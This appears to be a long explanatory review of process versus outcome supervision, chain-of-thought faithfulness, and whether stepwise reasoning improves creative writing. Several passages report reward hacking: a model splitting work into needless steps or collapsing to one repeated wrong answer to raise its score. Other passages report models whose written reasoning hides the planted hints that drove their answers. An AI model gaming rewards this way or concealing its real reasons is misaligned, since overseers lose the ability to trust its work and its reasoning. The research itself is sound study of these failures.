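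So the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the supervision varied. They used their best process reward model in place of human labelers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions. Some of these small models learned from its labels for each step, some from its labels for whole solutions, and some from checking final answers against the answer key. Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set. Whole-solution labels also gave better results than the answer key, probably because checking only the final answer counts solutions as correct even when they reach it through bad reasoning.

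The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions, but trained their outcome reward models on 96 solutions per problem. Lightman and colleagues found in their smaller experiment that a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision do about equally well, which fits the earlier result. Process supervision did better than outcome supervision as the number of labeled solutions grew. Lightman and colleagues also used harder problems, on which a typical solution contained an error somewhere, so marking the whole solution wrong gave the reward model little information.

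Uesato and colleagues had people check the steps behind right answers, while Lightman and colleagues scored the chosen solutions by their final answers alone. Lightman and colleagues' 78.2 percent may therefore include some solutions with faulty reasoning.

### The safety case

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer as well as more effective, because it rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people have approved and can follow. A good outcome is only a stand-in for good behavior, and a model may learn to exploit the difference. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, which might steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action instead, the assistant gets no reward for changing their later preferences.

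Safety measures often make a system perform worse, a loss known as an alignment tax. Here the safer method picked more right answers, so Lightman and colleagues call this a negative tax. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), makes the same argument but claims a negative tax only for mathematics.

The experiment supports only part of the argument. Lightman and colleagues never used the step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. They left that for later work and studied how well a reward model could choose among finished solutions. They showed that step labels produce a better reward model, but they did not show that the labels produce a model whose reasoning people would endorse.

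### Reasoning models that learn from answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, that was trained without process supervision. It received rewards for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the correct tags, regardless of what the reasoning contained. The researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

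The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question 16 times and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 answers are right and the format rewards are equal, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for the right ones and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes outputs with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Every token in an output gets the same value, including any nonsense in the reasoning before a right answer.

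During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait". These steps became more common because they led to right answers, even though nobody had labeled them as good.

The researchers give three reasons for not using a process reward model. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at that scale. Third, the model being trained can learn to produce outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computation and complicates the rest of training. The researchers still found such models useful for choosing among finished answers, the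 use that Lightman and colleagues had tested.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that step rewards might have prevented the self-correction. That is plausible given how people label steps. Under the instructions that Uesato and colleagues used, everything from the first major mistake onward counts as incorrect, even if the model later corrects the mistake. Training on such labels would therefore give a model little reward for writing "wait" and correcting itself.

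The finished R1 did receive some supervision of its process. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the researchers first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and trained on those. They also added a reward for the share of words in the right language:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

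This reward slightly lowered performance, but people preferred the result. The reward is feedback on the chain of thought, but only on its language, not its logic. R1's training therefore combined imitation of good reasoning with rewards that mostly didn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

### Step rewards since then

Sullivan and Koller (2026) write in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that learned step rewards remain uncommon in reinforcement learning because the labels are expensive and models learn to game the scores. But they also prove that GRPO already contains a kind of step reward, even when it checks only final answers.

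Suppose three of a group's outputs begin with the same words, and two of them end in the right answer. Training reinforces the shared opening in those two outputs and discourages it in the third. The combined effect is the same as if each copy of the opening had earned a reward of 2/3. After the outputs diverge, each continuation gets its own reward. The proof assumes a common variant of GRPO and a single update for each batch of outputs. If no two outputs begin alike, the step rewards disappear, but shared openings were common in the training runs Sullivan and Koller examined.

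A reward of 2/3 here estimates how often an opening leads to a right answer, not whether the opening is true. The sentence about there being "two days in a day" could get the full reward, since the model reached the right answer after it. So GRPO can identify steps that lead to right answers, which helps with credit assignment, but it doesn't supply the human judgment that the safety case depends on.

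Other researchers have tried to make explicit step scores harder to game. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes the gaming to the usual practice of summing rewards over the steps and proposes using the minimum reward instead. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) questions the scores themselves, because there is rarely a true value to compare them with. Finding the first incorrect step is a much clearer task, so the paper asks whether that alone can guide training. This returns reinforcement learning to the kind of label that people gave in the earlier studies.

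In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) applied self-consistency to step checking. They had a language model check every step of a solution 16 times, without an answer key, and took a majority vote on each step. The vote matched the researchers' own labels on 89 percent of 788 steps, compared with 76 percent for a single check. Giving the checker the correct answer helped less than voting, because the checker then tended to pass bad steps that led to a correct answer and fail good steps that led to a wrong one.

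The researchers trained a reward model on the voted labels and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The trained model averaged 47.4 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9 percent for training with the answer key. The reward model wrote out its reasons for each verdict, and training with a version that gave only verdicts produced an average of 44.1 percent. Although the reward model checked the steps, the model in training in this experiment received only an overall yes or no on each solution, with no separate score for each step.

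When Rahman and colleagues added step scores, the results depended on how the reward used them. In one version, 40 percent of the reward came from the share of steps marked correct. A failed solution with one bad step out of four earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30 from the step scores. If the model splits the same work into 20 steps with one bad one, it earns 0.38. The model learned to break simple operations into needless steps. When another version divided the reward by the number of steps, the model put the entire solution into a single step.

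A more careful version, which gave no credit to wrong steps in successful solutions and no blame to right steps in failed ones, did best. It averaged 44.0 percent on three of the tests, against 41.1 for the overall verdict. Padding could inflate its scores too, unless the researchers penalized extra steps. So step scores can still help in mathematics, but only with rules about what counts as a step.

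They also tried using self-consistency directly as a reward, by treating the most common of 16 answers as correct. At first this worked about as well as using the answer key, but after 150 training steps performance collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Majority voting can help select a good answer from a model that hasn't been trained to agree with itself, but agreement is a poor training reward.

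Outside mathematics, step scorers have had less success. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, used a scorer trained on mathematics to weight the votes on college-level multiple-choice questions. Compared with a plain vote, this added 4.80 percentage points in mathematics, 0.34 in philosophy and 0.20 in history. Training on step labels from many subjects helped. In law, the retrained scorer improved on a plain vote by 7.9 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for the mathematical one. But even the philosophy questions had an answer key, and the program that labeled the steps had access to it.

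### Whether the steps explain the answer

Feedback on written steps is most useful if those steps produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that they may not have, since most of the computation happens inside the network. Experiments by Wei and colleagues give good evidence that the text matters at least sometimes, because reasoning helped when it came before the answer but not when it came after. But a chain of thought can influence the answer and still leave out the factors that decided it.

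Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested for such omissions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted a bias in the prompt and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons for it without mentioning the pattern. Someone who read only the chain of thought would have taken the error for an ordinary mistake. Biased prompts lowered accuracy over 13 tasks by as much as 36 percentage points.

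Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the options, and picked out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Even with much longer chains of thought, the models revealed their use of the hint in only 1 to 20 percent of those cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

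Both experiments detect only one kind of failure. A model that leaves out a hint may still have relied on the rest of its reasoning, and a multiple-choice question with a planted hint is an unusual task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes an experiment that instead corrupts reasoning steps and checks whether the answer changes. Corrupting a step stopped having any effect about 70 to 85 percent of the way through the chain, apparently because the answer was already settled by then.

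Faithfulness rates also vary widely between models. The same paper cites a 2026 evaluation by Young of 12 open-weight models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Training method predicted the result better than model size did. In another experiment it cites, reinforcement learning on final answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points and left accuracy unchanged, as one would expect if the reward never depends on the steps. These percentages come from tests that measure different things, so they can't be compared with the 1 to 20 percent for hints.

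The newest measurement doesn't need a planted hint. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compare the earlier steps that a later step logically needs with the earlier steps that the model actually depends on. They estimate this dependence from how the model's predictions change when earlier steps are missing.

In the cafeteria problem, the steps are 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and the answer is 9. Given the second step, the answer follows without the first. If removing the first step still changes the model's prediction of the answer, the model depends on something that the text doesn't present as support. For an answer $Y$ to a question $q$, with steps $A$ of which $\sigma(Y)$ are the ones it needs, the two kinds of dependence are

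$$\text{unfaithful: } I(Y;\,A\setminus\sigma(Y)\mid q,\sigma(Y))\qquad \text{faithful: } I(Y;\,\sigma(Y)\mid q)$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing improves the prediction of another. The same quantities are calculated for every step and summed, and the unfaithfulness score is the unfaithful total divided by the overall total. A second score measures how much of the dependence goes to side branches that don't contribute to the answer.

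On mathematics and on questions that combine several facts, models were consistently less certain of their answers when the reasoning behind them was less faithful. Faithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was right, so a test score is a poor guide to whether the written steps explain the answer. The researchers also designed training objectives that improved both scores without lowering accuracy, which suggests that developers can train for faithfulness.

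The measure compares pieces of text with each other, so it can't detect a decision that the model made from the question alone. If a model would give the same answer whatever it wrote, the steps carry no information about the answer, and both quantities above are zero. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer before they write any reasoning.

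This weakens the safety case for process supervision more than the practical one. A student reading a solution needs correct steps, however the model found them, but someone who wants to control how a model reaches its decisions needs the written steps to be the ones it used. Rewarding steps that look good doesn't guarantee that.

### Advice that is hardest to follow where it applies

Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb favors process feedback for open-ended tasks because these tasks have no complete measure of success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes DeepSeek's success without step rewards to the checkable answers in mathematics and code, and adds that outcome rewards alone may not be enough for creative writing. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that using a language model to check answers worked well for short answers but poorly for long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective.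 DeepSeek relied on training with examples for creative writing.

But the same paper's first two objections to process reward models, that steps are hard to define and hard to judge, apply even more strongly to a story than to a proof. A program that judges steps can depend heavily on outside help, and for a story nobody could give it an answer key. When Zeng and colleagues took away both their labeling program's answer key and its definitions of good and bad steps, its agreement with the researchers' own judgment fell from 83 to 7 percent on a small sample of chains it had previously labeled fully correct.

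## The argument that creative writing needs more than stepwise inference

*COIG-Writer* makes this argument in two sentences of its review of earlier work. It says that process supervision, such as chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and "Let's think step by step", improves language models on tasks with explicit structure. It then argues that creative writing requires long-horizon narrative control, stylistic decisions and culturally informed choices that "go beyond stepwise logical inference".

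Asking a model for steps works well in arithmetic but won't be enough for a story. These three methods aren't process supervision in the strict sense, but the argument doesn't depend on that label.

A stylistic choice might be whether a narrator reports a death in one flat sentence or dwells on it for a page. On cultural choices, *COIG-Writer* criticizes models writing in Chinese for producing Western plots with superficial Chinese details, instead of following the traditional sequence of beginning, development, turn and conclusion. Neither kind of choice follows from the request the way 9 follows from 3 + 6.

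The paper doesn't explain why step-by-step reasoning would be insufficient for creative writing. Four differences between a story and a math problem could explain it, though some are more convincing than others.

A story has no single right ending, so voting on final answers doesn't work. The theory of Nadgir and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it assumes one correct output for every input. But many good endings can still have something in common, such as not contradicting the beginning.

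Also, only some of the steps in creative writing can be checked as right or wrong. If a character has brown eyes in scene 3 and green eyes in scene 30, a reader can point to the mistake, and it would be a mistake in almost any realistic story. But there is no reference to consult on whether scene 3 should have mentioned her eyes at all.

A story's quality is a property of the whole, since twelve good scenes can add up to a dull book. In their survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) recommend measuring individual attributes of a narrative instead of looking for one benchmark of "narrative quality". Such measures would be more precise, but they could miss how well the parts work together.

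The last difference is the hardest to get around, because a writer may have to make a choice long before anyone can tell whether it was a good one.

### A clue in chapter 2

Long-horizon control means managing facts, plan, pacing and voice across a whole long text, including choices that matter much later. For example, in a 20-chapter mystery novel, a guest named Vera tells everyone that this is her first visit to the house. In chapter 2, she goes down to the dark cellar for wine and finds the light switch at once, although it is behind a shelf. In chapter 20, the detective points out that she must have been there before.

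| What the writer has to control | What it involves in this story |
|---|---|
| Facts | The switch stays behind the shelf in every later scene. |
| What each character knows | The detective sees how quickly Vera finds the switch, and Vera doesn't realize it. |
| Plan | The chapters in between offer other suspects and give the detective a reason to think of the cellar again. |
| Pacing | An explanation in chapter 5 would end the mystery too soon, but after 18 chapters without a reminder, readers will have forgotten the switch. |
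| Voice | The narrator mentions the switch as casually as the wine, because a change of tone would give the clue away. |

Scholars of narrative distinguish the fabula, the events of a story in the order they happen, from the discourse, the way the text tells them. Vera's secret first visit comes near the start of the fabula and at the end of the discourse. A model could work out the events one after another, as in a word problem, and still have to decide when the reader learns of each one. That decision depends on chapters it hasn't written yet. A model that writes straight through from chapter 1 can't go back and add a clue after writing the ending, as a novelist can.

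*Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides such a clue into three parts, using Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Hound of the Baskervilles* as an example. The foreshadowing is that Sir Henry's boot disappears from his hotel room. The trigger is learning that the hound is real and that the villain, Stapleton, needs something with Sir Henry's scent. The payoff is the explanation that Stapleton stole the boot to set the hound on Sir Henry. If the payoff comes before the trigger, it spoils the suspense, and if it never comes, the theft makes no sense.

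### How often models lose the thread

Suppose a story has 40 scenes, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of contradicting an earlier fact. The chance that the whole story is consistent is

$$(1-0.02)^{40}\approx 0.45$$

So a model that gets 98 percent of its scenes right would still write a contradiction into more than half of its stories.

The 2 percent is made up, but it isn't far from measured rates. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then had another model, o4-mini, search the stories for contradictions and quote the conflicting passages. In one example, a lady in Victorian London takes out her iPhone. GPT-5, with reasoning, had the lowest rate, at 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.305, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520, and the weakest models had more than 3.

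If each of the 40 scenes has 1,500 words, the story is 60,000 words long. At GPT-5's rate it would contain about 0.7 contradictions, close to the 0.8 expected from a 2 percent chance per scene. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate it would contain about three. Li and colleagues found that errors grew roughly in proportion to length, but didn't test stories this long. The checking model may also have missed some contradictions, and all of these systems date from 2025 or earlier.

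The assumption that scenes are independent matters because one mistake can cause others. If a character who died in scene 12 turns up in scene 20, later scenes may build on the error. Li and colleagues found that certain types of error do tend to occur together. Suppose each scene has a 0.5 percent chance of setting off four contradictions at once. The average is still 0.8 per story, but 82 percent of stories now have none, and the rest have at least four each.

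The risk also varies within a story. Li and colleagues found errors mostly around the middle, and in passages where the model's next-word predictions were less certain, even though later scenes have more facts to contradict. The formula also leaves out revision. A writer can fix contradictions when rereading the draft, in which case the relevant number is how many mistakes remain afterward.

A novel can also have flaws that aren't contradictions, such as a clue that goes nowhere because the detective never mentions the cellar again. Some contradictions hardly matter, while one about the location of the light switch would ruin the solution.

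Yun and colleagues tested whether models follow up on clues. They cut off summaries of published books just before a payoff and asked for the next sentence. A second model scored that sentence 1 if it matched the direction of the original story, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the story. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.569 with an ordinary prompt, and many of the models' continuations were plausible sentences that ignored the clue. Its average was 0.911 with a system that keeps a list of open clues and their triggers.

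That comparison favors the system, because the system also puts the expected payoff into the prompt. The test penalizes an ordinary model for inventing a different explanation, even a good one. In a second, more informative experiment, the models read a story bit by bit and had to recognize when a payoff had arrived. GPT-4.1 mini did so in 58.0 percent of cases when the prompt told it about the clue and in 69.8 percent with the tracking system. Most of its errors came from placing the payoff too early. Three smaller models gained only 1.5 to 6.3 points, so a list of clues doesn't much help a model that can't tell when a payoff is due.

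### The study cited in support

*COIG-Writer* cites one source for its claim that creative writing goes beyond stepwise inference. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) compared stories by professional writers with stories by language models. They asked eight experts, including novelists and professors of creative writing, how they would measure creativity in fiction, and turned the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests. One test is whether the ending feels "natural and earned", and another is whether the story has turns that are both surprising and appropriate.

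The professional stories were 12 pieces from *The New Yorker*, by writers such as Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from a one-sentence summary of each plot. The resulting 48 stories averaged about 1,400 words. Ten other experts read them without knowing who wrote what. Three experts applied all 14 tests to each story, which produced 2,016 verdicts. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were passes, overall and for six of the tests.

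| Test | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 tests | 84.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 8.7 |
| Pacing | 94.4 | 61.1 | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| Coherence of the whole | 91.7 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| Ending | 91.7 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 8.3 |
| Surprising but fitting turns | 88.9 | 30.6 | 19.4 | 11.1 |
| Language and literary devices | 88.9 | 13.9 | 36.1 | 5.6 |
| Meaning below the surface | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 |

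The gap is very large, and the experts' comments are consistent with models lacking control over the story as a whole. The experts mentioned characters who appear without warning and vanish without having any effect, and endings that drift into remarks about legacy and community.

The individual scores fit the claim about long-horizon control less well. If that were the main weakness, the models should have done worst on pacing, coherence and endings. Both struggled with endings, but both did better on pacing than on any other test. Claude also did fairly well on coherence, while failing almost every time on subtext and most of the time on figurative language. The study therefore supports the point about stylistic decisions at least as well as the point about long-horizon control. Its stories are also a limited test of long-horizon control, since 1,400 words is shorter than most chapters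 of a novel.

The study provides even less evidence about step-by-step prompts, because Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't use any to write the stories. They told the model to "Directly start with the story", which left no room for a visible plan. The first drafts were too short, so they had the models rewrite them at greater length, up to 20 times. In early trials, they added an example story to the prompt or told the model that it was an expert in fiction, but saw no appreciable improvement. They never compared stories written with and without a chain of thought.

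They also judged the finished story instead of the process behind it, partly because a model's process can't be observed in an interpretable way. They found that three models from 2023, given a simple prompt, wrote much worse stories than some of the best-known living writers, but this doesn't rule out that a better process would have helped.

Chakrabarty and colleagues did use step-by-step prompts when they had the same three models judge the stories. To test whether the fictional world was believable, the model listed details that appeal to each of the five senses, gave its reasoning, and then answered yes or no. The researchers compared these verdicts with the experts' majority verdict using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The averages were 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude.

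Step-by-step reasoning did not make these models competent critics. Without a comparison to judgments made without it, we can't tell whether it helped a little, had no effect or made the judgments worse.

The experts themselves agreed only moderately on individual tests (0.41 on a related measure), but they agreed more clearly on how many tests a story passed in total (a correlation of 0.69 between their counts). This is some evidence that readers can agree about a story as a whole while disagreeing about its parts. But the tests reflect a particular taste, as Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge. Their experts mostly came from Western literary fiction, and a play in the tradition of Bertolt Brecht, which deliberately lacks a satisfying ending, could fail the test for endings.

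### Learning to plan a twist

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), which *COIG-Writer* doesn't cite, gives a better argument for the difficulty of long-horizon control. It starts from the familiar complaint that small errors add up. If every token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 200-token text has about an 87 percent chance of containing a mistake. This is the same arithmetic as for the 40 scenes, and it fits fiction badly because most alternative words in a story aren't mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan don't consider accumulated errors the main problem either, because software could check the output, go back and try again.

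They are more worried about what a model learns during training. When it trains on an existing text, it predicts each token given all the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. They designed a puzzle to show how this can go wrong. Several paths lead away from a starting point, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a specified goal. The puzzle is easy to solve by working backward from the goal, because only one path leads there.

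During training, however, the model sees the correct path up to each point it predicts. It can get each later point right by looking up what comes next, without using the goal. Only the first move requires planning, and once the model has learned this shortcut, training on the rest of the path no longer helps it learn to plan that move.

The researchers trained three models on 200,000 of these puzzles. The models solved about 49 percent of new puzzles with two paths and about 20 percent of those with five, no better than guessing. When the researchers trained the same models to write the path backward, accuracy rose above 96 percent.

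Bachmann and Nagarajan then apply the idea to a story. Alex's friend Bob suddenly turns on him, fights him and loses. In his last words, Bob reveals that he was a double agent who lost on purpose to keep an evil king's trust, and he passes on secrets that help Alex defeat the king. The writer has to decide that Bob is a double agent before writing the betrayal. But a model in training sees the betrayal and the confession before the resolution, so it can predict the resolution without learning that the writer planned it first. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then contrive explanations for them.

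The researchers haven't tested this on stories and say that would be hard. They didn't show the failure in very large models and leave open whether it affects ordinary text generation. After training with teacher forcing, reasoning models are also rewarded for whole outputs, which could teach them some planning that the earlier training doesn't.

The backward puzzle is also an argument for written steps. The models failed when they had to make the first move before working out the rest, and succeeded when they could start from the goal. A mystery writer who settles on the culprit before writing chapter 1 does something similar. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest training with chains of thought as a direct way around the problem, but they write that it is "unclear how that is possible" for unstructured tasks such as stories. The right steps in the puzzle are the path in reverse, but somebody would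 have to work out what the right steps are for a novel.

### Three claims of different strength

"Creative writing needs more than stepwise inference" could mean that step-by-step prompts help writing less than they help mathematics. This modest claim about test scores would still be true if such prompts improved stories a little. It fits the results of Sprague and colleagues, who found large gains in mathematics and almost none on most other tasks, though very few of their tests involved writing anything long.

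It could also mean that planning once, at the start, is not enough. An outline of the novel about Vera might include both the cellar and the solution. While writing chapter 9, the model might then have another guest explain where the switch is, which would destroy the clue unless the model changes the outline or the scene. Written steps could still be very useful if the model keeps writing them. Testing this claim requires comparing planning once with planning throughout.

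Neither Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment nor the path puzzle establishes the strongest version of the argument, that no chain of written steps can supply the control a long text needs. That would take something like a proof that part of a writer's work can't be expressed in text at all.

*COIG-Writer* proposes more detailed written reasoning as its remedy, so it can't be rejecting stepwise reasoning itself. It pairs each text in its training data with an account of the decisions behind it, covering the initial plan, structure, style, cultural references, plot development and revision. It criticizes earlier planning methods because they mostly deal with broad structure and leave out finer decisions, such as how a motif develops or how a voice sounds.

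### Plans and drafts as a chain of thought

The main objection to the argument is that a chain of thought doesn't have to consist of logical inferences. Wei and colleagues thought the method could apply, at least in principle, to any task that people can solve through language. A model can write anything before its final answer. It could name the murderer, list what each guest knows, choose the chapters that mention the cellar, draft the whole story, search the draft for contradictions and rewrite it. Everything in the table about Vera can be written down, and many novelists keep notes like these.

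This is a good answer to the claim that written steps can't supply control, but it doesn't show that a prompt will make a model produce useful notes. "Let's think step by step" doesn't mention suspects or pacing. Someone who writes a longer prompt asking for a timeline, a list of clues and a second draft has already supplied part of the control. In Yun and colleagues' system, the list of clues is ordinary text, but a separate procedure checks after each scene which triggers have occurred and gives the model the clues to resolve next.

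Good notes also have to affect the text. A model can lose track of its plan as a story gets longer, and a note reading "mention the switch casually" doesn't specify which casual sentence to write. The model could write ten versions and keep the best, but it would have to recognize the best one. The models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested as judges couldn't do that reliably, even when they wrote out their reasoning. The researchers suggested that a model could revise a story until it passed most of the tests, but only if it could first apply the tests as experts do.

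If a chain of thought is defined so broadly that outlines, character notes and complete drafts all count, then almost any way of writing a novel is chain-of-thought reasoning, and a result about one kind of step is weak evidence about another. The experiments that made the method famous used a few lines of arithmetic, so we can't tell from their results whether a page of notes about Vera helps as much in writing a mystery.

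## What step-by-step reasoning adds to a piece of writing, as measured

Several teams have tested whether a plan or a chain of thought improves a piece of writing, mostly on short texts judged by a model rather than human readers. If the model's scores don't reflect what readers care about, these tests could miss a real improvement or show one that doesn't exist.

### How far model judges agree with readers

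LitBench (2025) tests how well models judge creative writing, using pairs of stories in which human readers preferred one. Guessing would pick the preferred story half the time. General-purpose models pick it up to about 73 percent of the time, and models trained on readers' preferences pick it about 78 percent of the time.

If the errors are random, they mostly make differences look smaller. Suppose readers prefer stories written from a plan 60 percent of the time. A judge that agrees with them on 73 percent of pairs, whichever story they prefer, would choose the planned story in this share of cases:

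$$0.60\times 0.73+0.40\times 0.27\approx 0.55$$

Half of the advantage disappears. The remaining half is still in the right direction and would be detectable with enough pairs, although adding pairs doesn't correct for a biased judge.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found a strong bias in Llama 3.3 70B as a judge of stories. They took 100 short stories by people on a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who wrote them. For creativity, people gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the model stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every model story a 5, and it also gave all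 the model stories full marks for originality, fluency and several other qualities.

A judge that already gives a model's stories full marks can't show whether planning improves them. Llama's creativity scores were most closely linked to its ratings of how elaborate a story was, while people's depended more on novelty, originality and surprise. Such a judge might also rate stories as more creative when planning had only made them more detailed.

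Llama did little better at ranking the human stories. Its Kendall rank correlation with the readers was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. If there were no ties, 0.23 would mean that Llama and the readers ordered about 62 percent of pairs the same way, well short of the LitBench figures. Some of the disagreement comes from the readers, whose ratings are also noisy because each story had only about two on average. Most readers were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in a translation made by a model. Tutone and colleagues also tested only one judge, which is older than the models whose stories it judged.

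The language models that judged stories for Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote out their reasoning, but their verdicts were almost unrelated to the experts'. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) tested the effect of reasoning by training three small models to review stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words. Each review gave a score and a comment on 14 tests adapted from those of Chakrabarty and colleagues. One version of each model learned to write the review straight away, and another learned to write out a reviewer's reasoning first.

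Models finished almost every review when they wrote it directly, but only 86 to 91 percent when they reasoned first. In nearly nine out of ten failures, the model got stuck repeating itself in its reasoning. One model made the same remark about a story's opening 703 times. About 96 percent of these loops occurred on three of the 14 tests, and all three require a list. The pacing test was the worst, perhaps because the model has to list every scene that speeds up or slows down time, and it is hard to know when such a list is complete.

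When the reasoning finished, it helped slightly. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with reasoning came a little closer to the reference scores when it wrote out its reasoning than when it skipped it, but the version trained without reasoning came closer still. The reference scores came from larger models, so Liu and colleagues measured how well a small model reproduces a larger model's scores for a story, with no human readers involved. Larger models may also be less prone to loops.

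### Planning, voting and revising

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. This is a small-scale version of writing toward a planned ending, since the writer knows how each paragraph must end and has to work toward it.

GPT-4 did the task in three ways. In the first, it simply wrote the passage. In the second, it made a brief plan and then wrote the passage, which is zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting with a plan as the chain of thought. The third way was a search:

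1. GPT-4 writes five different plans.
2. It reads all five, analyzes them and votes for the most promising. It does this five times, and the plan with the most votes wins.
3. It writes five passages from the winning plan.
4. It votes five times on the passages in the same way.

Unlike ordinary self-consistency, this works even when all five plans are different, because the model votes for a numbered option.

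GPT-4 also scored the results for coherence from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores over 100 sets of sentences. The last column shows the scores with GPT-3.5 as the writer.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | 6.19 | 4.47 |
| Plan, then passage | 6.93 | 5.16 |
| Search over plans and passages | 7.56 | 6.62 |
| Passage only, then up to five revisions | 7.67 | not reported |
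| Search, then up to five revisions | 7.91 | not reported |

The plan added about 0.7 points for both models, but GPT-4 was scoring its own writing, and people never compared the planned passages with the unplanned ones. Some of the paper's authors did compare planning with searching. They read 100 pairs without knowing which was which, and preferred the search 41 times and the single plan 21 times. They found the other 38 pairs about equally coherent. If the methods were equal, a split at least as uneven as 41 to 21 would occur less than 2 percent of the time.

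The search had a big advantage, however, because GPT-4 could write five passages and keep the best. Yao and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 writing five passages without a plan and voting on the best, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better plans rather than from more drafts to choose from.

For revision, GPT-4 took a passage written without a plan, judged whether it was already "perfectly coherent", and rewrote it if not. After up to five rounds, the average score was 7.67, slightly higher than for the search. On this task, revising a finished draft raised GPT-4's scores more than planning it first.

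Coherence is also only part of good writing, and a dull passage that connects the four sentences neatly could get a high score. A four-paragraph text is also too short to show whether a plan keeps a long story on track. The experiment does show that a written plan can help with more than arithmetic. In the same paper, GPT-4's score on GSM8K rose from 51 to 86 percent when it wrote out steps. That gain can't be compared directly with the rise in coherence from 6.19 to 6.93, because GSM8K scores are the share of right answers, while coherence scores are opinions on a ten-point scale.

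### Writing with thinking on and off

The same difficulty arises with reasoning models. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with counterparts that answer directly, using two collections of writing tasks, WritingBench and HelloBench, and two sets of math problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. Each table cell shows the score without thinking, then the score with it.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek V3.1 and R1 |
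|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 78.2 → 79.1 | 71.2 → 71.8 | 78.8 → 79.0 |
| HelloBench | 79.8 → 80.4 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 77.4 → 78.0 |
| MATH-500 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 92.2 → 98.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 → 73.9 | 20.9 → 67.3 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

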